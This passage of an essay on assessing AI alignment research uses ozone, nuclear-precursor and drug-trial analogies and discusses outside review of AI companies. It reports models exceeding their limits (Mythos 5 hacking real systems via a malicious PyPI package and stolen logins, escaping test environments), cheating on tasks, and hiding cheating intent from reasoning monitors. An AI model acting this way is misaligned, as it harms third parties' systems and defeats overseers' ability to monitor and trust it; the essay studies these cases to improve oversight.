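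For a catastrophe, the comparison fails completely. If an event happens at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λ is about 3/T, so T years without the event can rule out only higher rates than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, and the absence of an AI catastrophe since then rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year, which almost nobody believed were likely.

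### Simulating the world avoided: the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Scientists cannot observe what would have happened without the agreement, so they simulated it.

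In 2009, Newman and colleagues published a simulation in which ozone-destroying gases kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost 67% of its 1980 ozone, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then collapsed within five years. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted that collapse. Van Dijk and colleagues later combined simulations of this kind with data on skin cancer and estimated that the Montreal Protocol would be preventing about two million cases a year by 2030.

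These results are convincing because researchers can measure the reactions in a laboratory and test the models against the ozone hole that formed over Antarctica. The assumption about human behaviour is weaker. At 3% a year, emissions grow 4.4-fold in 50 years, but at 1% they grow only 1.6-fold. Even without the Protocol, governments might have acted later, once skin cancer rates started to rise. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what CFCs would have done than of what the treaty prevented.

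The method requires a known mechanism, and none is known for an AI catastrophe. Chemists can calculate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs destroys, but no equation connects a training method to the chance that people lose control of AI, so economists such as Jones have to assume the connection.

AI developers have one advantage over atmospheric scientists because they can train the same model twice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes an experiment with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers took a copy of the model saved partway through training and continued training it with additional alignment exercises. In one kind of exercise, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The researchers then used 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 (best) to 10, to test how readily each version made excuses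 for breaking rules.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Partway through training | 5.2 |
| After further training with more alignment exercises | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

The difference between 2.8 and 4.1 is a fairly direct estimate of what the additional exercises would have achieved. Few other assessments of alignment research have such a good counterfactual. But the estimate covers only the model's behaviour in tests. To estimate the harm avoided, an assessor would also need to know how test scores relate to harm in the world.

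### Precursor events at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk of reactor accidents partly from events that could have led to them. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. For each event, analysts estimate how likely it was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 5% of the time, and operators fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases. (These numbers are invented, and real plants have more safeguards.) If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is

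0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

If one generator was already broken when the power went out, its chance of failure was 1, and the result is

1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

The second event was 20 times as dangerous as the first, although neither did any damage. Analysts can also assess a fault that never mattered. If the generator was broken for 94 days and the plant loses outside power three times a century, the fault added

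0.03 × (94/365) × (0.005 − 0.00025) ≈ 0.00004

to the chance of core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least one in a thousand. The most recent significant one was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where inspectors found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor lid along with faults in the emergency cooling. The NRC put the risk at 6 in 1,000.

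Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of accidents, even if none happened:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities / reactor-years of operation

Ten events over 100 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a severe accident, imply a rate of 0.0001 severe accidents per reactor-year. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first analysts went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated one severe accident per 435 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered changes in response to Three Mile Island, the estimate was one per 6,250. An assessor could not have detected this 14-fold improvement by counting accidents over two years. However, Sattison warns against reading long-term trends from the programme's reports because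 its methods changed so often.

Counting precursors is a poor substitute for adding up their probabilities. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. Preventing half of the 72 would have cut the count nearly in half but reduced the total risk by less than a fifth.

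The method also depends on complete reporting. Plants must by law report safety failures, and NRC inspectors work permanently on site. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, of which the NRC analysed 24 in more detail. It identified ten precursors, including one for which there was no report. The agency must also report the most serious events to Congress each year. In June 2026, it announced that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met the criteria in fiscal year 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

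### Anthropic's incidents as precursors

In the same September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

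Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots". To treat them as precursors in the NRC's sense, an assessor would need to know how often such situations arise. The incidents involved seven runs, but the rate depends on the choice of denominator.

| Denominator | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| The 141,006 evaluation runs in its first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
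| Simulated repeats of a similar task with Mythos 5 | not stated | severely harmful action in about 80% |

The missing denominator is the number of runs in which a model really was online, had been told that it wasn't, and could not complete the task by permitted means. Ten such runs would mean the models were very dangerous in that situation, while 10,000 would mean they nearly always behaved well. The simulated repeats suggest that the first is closer for Mythos 5, but Anthropic warns that such tests may not predict real-world behaviour. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the repeats.

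An assessor would also need to know how likely such an incident is to lead to a catastrophe. The exercises deliberately ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and the isolation from the internet failed at the same time. The NRC looks specifically for this kind of overlap, such as one generator breaking down while another is out for maintenance.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar to an NRC analysis when they checked which other safeguards would have stopped the models. They concluded that the filters on the company's public models would have blocked the three incidents they studied in depth. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught two of the three, but probably not the one involving Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor assessed its actions as if that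 were true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

That result makes it hard to multiply probabilities as in the generator example. Suppose a model's faulty reasoning leads it to a harmful action once in 100 runs, and a monitor misses one harmful action in ten. If the two failures are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 1,000 runs. If the same faulty reasoning also causes the monitor to miss the action, one gets through once in 100 runs.

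People also disagree about whether these incidents are on the path to a catastrophe. The models were trying to complete their assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or of attempts to hide. Someone who expects disaster to come from reckless agents will see the Mythos 5 case as a serious precursor, while someone who expects it to come from models that secretly pursue their own aims will learn less from the case.

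AI has nothing like the NRC's reporting system either. Anthropic voluntarily searched its records and published what it found, but its first search missed an incident. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", but the definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a company could decide that a near miss in testing doesn't qualify. If only the most open companies report incidents, they will look more dangerous than companies that don't.

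Precursor analysis could still work despite these gaps. The NRC's first analysts had only crude models, with the same few accident sequences for every plant of a given type, and they estimated failure rates from operating records. AI companies could test their safeguards to measure how often they fail. But AI researchers have no agreed list of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, whereas nuclear engineers knew how a reactor core melts.

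### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Doctors treat high blood pressure, for example, because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Surrogates save time but can be badly misleading.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. The investigators gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to continue on it or switch to a placebo. Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991, after following patients for an average of ten months.

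| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

Every patient in the trial had responded well by the surrogate measure, a reduction in extra heartbeats, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could cause rhythms that were more dangerous.

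A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is therefore not enough. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient had should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The heartbeat count failed this test in CAST because the drugs affected survival in ways the count did not capture.

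Few surrogates meet Prentice's condition exactly, so statisticians usually compare many trials. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the real outcome. If the points lie close to a line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is a reasonable guide to its effect on the real outcome. This method requires many trials that measured both effects, preferably of treatments that work in different ways.

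### Safety benchmarks as surrogates

Alignment researchers often judge a method by whether it improves a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Ren and colleagues questioned this practice in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined several tests of general ability into one capability score for each of many models, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, at about 0.8. A company could therefore make its models more capable and present the higher benchmark score as progress on safety.

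A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something that matters to users, such as how often a model makes false claims. But a higher score is weak evidence that alignment research caused the improvement.

Results on some newer tests do not simply track capability. In one Anthropic test, a model can finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 35% for the older Opus 4.8 and none for Mythos 5.1.

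Independent testing has also grown. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the job. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), this benchmark has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

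The results range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies also make some of the most capable models, so an assessor would want to repeat Ren and colleagues' analysis before attributing the difference to better alignment.

Cheating on ordinary tasks is itself a frequent harm, so the benchmark needs no justification as a surrogate when it is used to measure that cheating. It becomes a surrogate when people use it to predict something worse. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes that inference about higher-stakes settings.

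Anthropic has some experimental evidence that making a model more willing to cheat can lead to worse behaviour. Its researchers built a simple simulation of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's willingness to cheat and saw worse behaviour follow, although only in a simulation.

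The same experiment is also a reason for caution, because Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, even though it had already attacked real systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment that severe either. When the company compared two versions of Mythos 5, the one trained without the alignment exercises scored only slightly worse, within the normal variation between training runs. The company left the exercises out, which it now considers a mistake.

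Measured rates of cheating also vary widely between audits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of AI models on security exercises. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, another found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different denominators. Instructions also affect the rate, and a strict warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%. An assessor comparing two models' cheating rates therefore has to check that both models had the same instructions and the same auditor.

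The equivalent of the CAST result would be a training method that lowers the cheating score while making models more dangerous. This could happen if the method taught models to hide their cheating. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but mostly stopped writing about it, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have detected less cheating.

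Publishing a ranking gives companies a reason to train for it. Keeping the tasks private prevents memorisation, but a company can still write similar tasks and train on them. Improvement on a test that nobody was training for is better evidence. For example, Anthropic began to measure biased reasoning closely only after the incidents, and then found that its two newest models already had the lowest rates.

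To validate the cheating score, developers could apply ten or more different training methods to similar models. They would record how much each method changed the score and how much it changed the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use:

change in harmful actions = a + b × change in cheating score + error

A clearly positive b and small errors would show that the score is a useful surrogate for frequent harms. Companies have the records needed to estimate b, but outsiders don't. Nobody can estimate it for a catastrophe, because the left-hand side of the equation has always been zero.

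### Loss-avoidance studies of natural disasters

Engineers don't have to wait for a storm to estimate how much damage a flood wall or a stronger roof would prevent. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), a report by the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated that $27 billion of federal spending on disaster prevention across the United States since 1993 would save about $160 billion, or $6 for every dollar, and that adopting modern building codes saved $11 per dollar. The sponsors included the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which awards many of the federal grants for disaster prevention, and the International Code Council, which writes building codes.

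For each kind of disaster, the calculation combines its yearly probability with the damage it would do before and after the improvement:

yearly saving = Σ probability × (damage before − damage after)

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. Raising the house costs $8,000 and would reduce the damage to $10,000, so it saves an average of $900 a year. Over 75 years, at a discount rate of 2.2%, these savings are worth about $32,900 today, or roughly $4 per dollar spent. At 7%, they are worth $12,800, or $1.60 per dollar.

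Most of the inputs come from experience. Hydrologists have decades of river records, and insurers know how much damage a metre of water does to a house. Analysts can also check the estimate after a real flood by comparing raised houses with similar ones that were not raised.

A company could do the same for data that coding agents destroy, using the cost of past losses and the share that a new safeguard would have prevented. It would have to keep measuring, because a new AI model can change the rate of accidents within weeks, while a river's flood risk may change slowly over 75 years.

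For an AI catastrophe, neither the probability nor the effect of the safeguard comes from records, so the disaster engineers' formula becomes the same expected-benefit calculation that economists use for AI risk, and relies on the same guesses. Even the engineers' records are a less reliable guide to the rarest disasters. A hydrologist with 80 years of measurements has to extrapolate to a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, but can at least start from smaller floods on the same river. Small AI accidents may not provide such a starting point, because they may not have the same causes as a loss of control.

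## Assessing research that cannot be published

AI companies keep private much of the evidence an assessor of alignment research would want, such as training records and logs of what models did in ordinary use. Some of it has commercial value, because a rival could copy a better training method. Some would help people misuse AI, since a full description of a safeguard helps anyone trying to get around it. Governments also classify research that bears on weapons or intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

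These may be good reasons, but they leave outsiders with a sample that the company chose. If a company publishes a share s of its projects, and a share a of those succeeded, then its overall success rate lies in this range:

s × a ≤ overall success rate ≤ s × a + (1 − s)

Suppose a company runs 100 alignment projects and publishes 20, of which 16 worked. Its overall success rate could be anything from 16% to 96%, and reading the 20 papers more carefully won't narrow that range. An assessor could narrow it by examining 20 of the other 80 projects, chosen at random. If five of those had worked, the best estimate for the whole company would be 36%, with a plausible range of roughly 25% to 55%.

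### Confidential case studies in the REF

The REF lets universities submit impact case studies that the public can't read. For commercially sensitive work, the university gets permission from the organisation concerned and submits the full text. Panel members, who have a duty of confidentiality, read and score it like any other case. The REF then publishes a redacted version or nothing. For classified work, the university has to ask for permission in advance and explain what security clearance a reader would need, so that the REF can find assessors who have it.

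In the 2021 REF, about 6% of the case studies did not appear in the public database, mostly because they were confidential. Nobody outside the REF can tell whether confidential cases score higher or lower than public ones.

The assessors see more than the public does, but the university still chooses which cases they see. Similarly, if an AI company showed an outside panel only its best safety projects, the panel would learn nothing about the others.

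### Cleared reviews of secret research

Reviewers of the American nuclear weapons laboratories have wider access. At Congress's request, a National Academies committee whose members had security clearances examined the three laboratories and published its findings in 2013. It judged their science and engineering to be good, but warned that trust between the laboratories and the agency that oversees them had eroded. An outsider could not have learned either finding from the laboratories' published papers.

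Cleared reviewers can also check a single claim. In 2006, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the laboratories' classified work on how plutonium ages inside warheads. In its public summary, JASON agreed that most types of warhead core would last at least 100 years. Readers could not check the data, but they knew what reviewers outside the laboratories had concluded after examining the work.

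Secret research can also go badly wrong. American military and intelligence agencies spent about $20 million over more than 20 years on research into "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. In 1995 the CIA commissioned an outside evaluation from the American Institutes for Research, which found that the results had never guided an intelligence operation. In some of the experiments, the scientist in charge also judged how well the descriptions matched the targets. Journal reviewers would probably have objected to this much sooner.

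### How companies judge their own research

Many companies divide a research project into stages with a review, or "gate", between them. At each gate, managers compare the results with criteria they set earlier, then continue, change or stop the project. They also check whether product teams use the results, and they track the whole portfolio with measures such as the share of sales from recent products.

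The drug company AstraZeneca published unusually detailed evidence on this. Its scientists reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that only 4% of the drug candidates had got through the last stage of clinical trials. They partly blamed targets that rewarded teams for the number of candidates they produced. They could discover the problem only because the company had records of its failures. The company adopted new criteria, such as strong evidence that the drug acts on the right target, and the success rate rose to 19% for 2012 to 2016. The new criteria may not explain all of the improvement, because this is a before-and-after comparison by the company's own employees and the company also cut its number of projects.

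An AI company could review its alignment research in the same way, since it knows which projects it stopped, which methods went into which model and what happened afterwards. But at its gates, the company may favour methods that help the product over evidence that it should delay its next model. The managers who set the criteria for safety projects should therefore include some who aren't responsible for the release date.

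### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

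The later reviews show that an insider's assessment can be weak even when the company means to be careful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of AI, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and wording, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

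The terms of the reviews have varied. The table shows three reviews from autumn 2026, including METR (2026) on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and METR's own tests | To review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
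| Misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions, minor changes |
| Pace of research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | To redact anything not already public | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest rights over the October review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers had seen only one document, so there was less to protect. A company will probably want to remove more when an evaluator has seen more, so a report may have no redactions just because its authors saw little.

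### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

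*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

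speed-up = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 / yearly rise before

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

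Including the newer, unreleased internal models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. This reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but thought that other factors unrelated to AI had mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very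 loose evidence.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but did not see the full report. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

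METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, not the value of its alignment work. Anthropic could double the pace at which it improves its models without making any progress in alignment research. But an evaluator with similar access could answer questions about alignment that outsiders can't, such as whether the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* changed how Anthropic trains its models.

### The gap between the public and private risk reports

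METR also published a criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Brinsa, the public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

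In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so "less than two" was misleading even if the central estimate was right.

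This is good evidence for the value of giving outsiders access, because nobody could have found the problem by reading the public report. A few days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The filing does not show that METR changed anyone's mind, since Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

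### Who else may see the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

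The same day, 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that has to scrutinise the industry. This is a strong argument against the commercial objection, since a committee of MPs does not compete with Anthropic. The report could still leak, but weapons reviewers deal with that risk through security clearances and secure rooms, and a committee could read the report at Anthropic's office instead of keeping a copy. Few MPs could judge the technical evidence by themselves, so they would need an adviser who could see it too. Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress demand the full report.

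### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on staff willing to talk. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

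OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise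 to let outside monitors in.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company's announcement would look much the same whether it was honestly enforcing a fair rule about secrets or using that rule to get rid of critics. Either way, employees who read about the case may become more careful about what they tell evaluators. If METR's 15 interviewees at Anthropic had feared for their jobs, METR might have heard only what the company wanted it to hear. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the interviews, would protect both the company's secrets and the interviewees.

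### Outside auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House set dates on 3 December, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first audits may start before the standards are ready.

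Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need to be independent and should not own shares in the company. Barring share ownership removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften criticism.

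### Unpublished evaluations by funders

Funders keep assessments private too. One programme leader says that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has evaluated the MATS fellowship in detail without publishing the results. If so, the lack of a published comparison group in the audit of talent programmes doesn't mean that nobody has assessed MATS carefully.

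Other funders can't use an evaluation they haven't read. They don't know whether it followed up rejected applicants, how many people responded or what it found about weaker fellows. They may treat continued funding as a sign that the results were good. If three more funders then support MATS because Coefficient Giving does, MATS will appear to have passed four assessments instead of one.

Funders have decent reasons to keep evaluations private, since an honest evaluation of a fellowship may discuss how individual young researchers performed. A funder could still publish the method, response rates and overall results without naming anyone.

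### Private candour and public checking

The best argument for private assessment is that people admit more when their answers won't be published. A team leader may tell a trusted evaluator that a safety method failed, but would write something much vaguer in a report that journalists, investors and rivals will read. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shown it much less. Some evidence is also dangerous to publish, regardless of anyone's motives.

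Public checking finds mistakes that insiders miss, such as the apparent mismatch of units in Jones's model of AI risk. METR's redacted evidence especially needs a second opinion, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

A reader of a redacted assessment can start by separating the findings that public evidence supports from those that rest on trust. In METR's case, published evidence supports the finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since October 2025, though the size of the change is uncertain. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up rests largely on METR's judgement.

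How far that judgement should move a reader depends on how often the evaluator would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that AI caused most of the speed-up, and thinks METR would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not. The reader's estimate should rise to 75%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If Anthropic had picked the evidence to support that conclusion, the 30% might be 60%, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 60%. A second evaluator who saw the same files would help catch errors of reasoning, but not a bias in the files. Anthropic's agreement with METR adds little evidence, because although fast progress alarms regulators, it also attracts investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

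Readers should also be careful about building on a redacted number. Cotra assumes that research progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

speed of progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power grows no faster than before, effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates that better algorithms are arriving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises the figure to perhaps ten. This is a reasonable way to explore what METR's finding would mean, but squaring also magnifies uncertainty, so METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.7 to 9. The estimate of ten is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported on Slack, but those polls are too weak to confirm it.

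Redactions could also expire. Details of how Anthropic trained a model in 2026 will probably be of little use to its rivals by 2028. If the company agreed now to release them in 2028, outsiders could then check whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence, and would know how much to trust METR's next redacted report.
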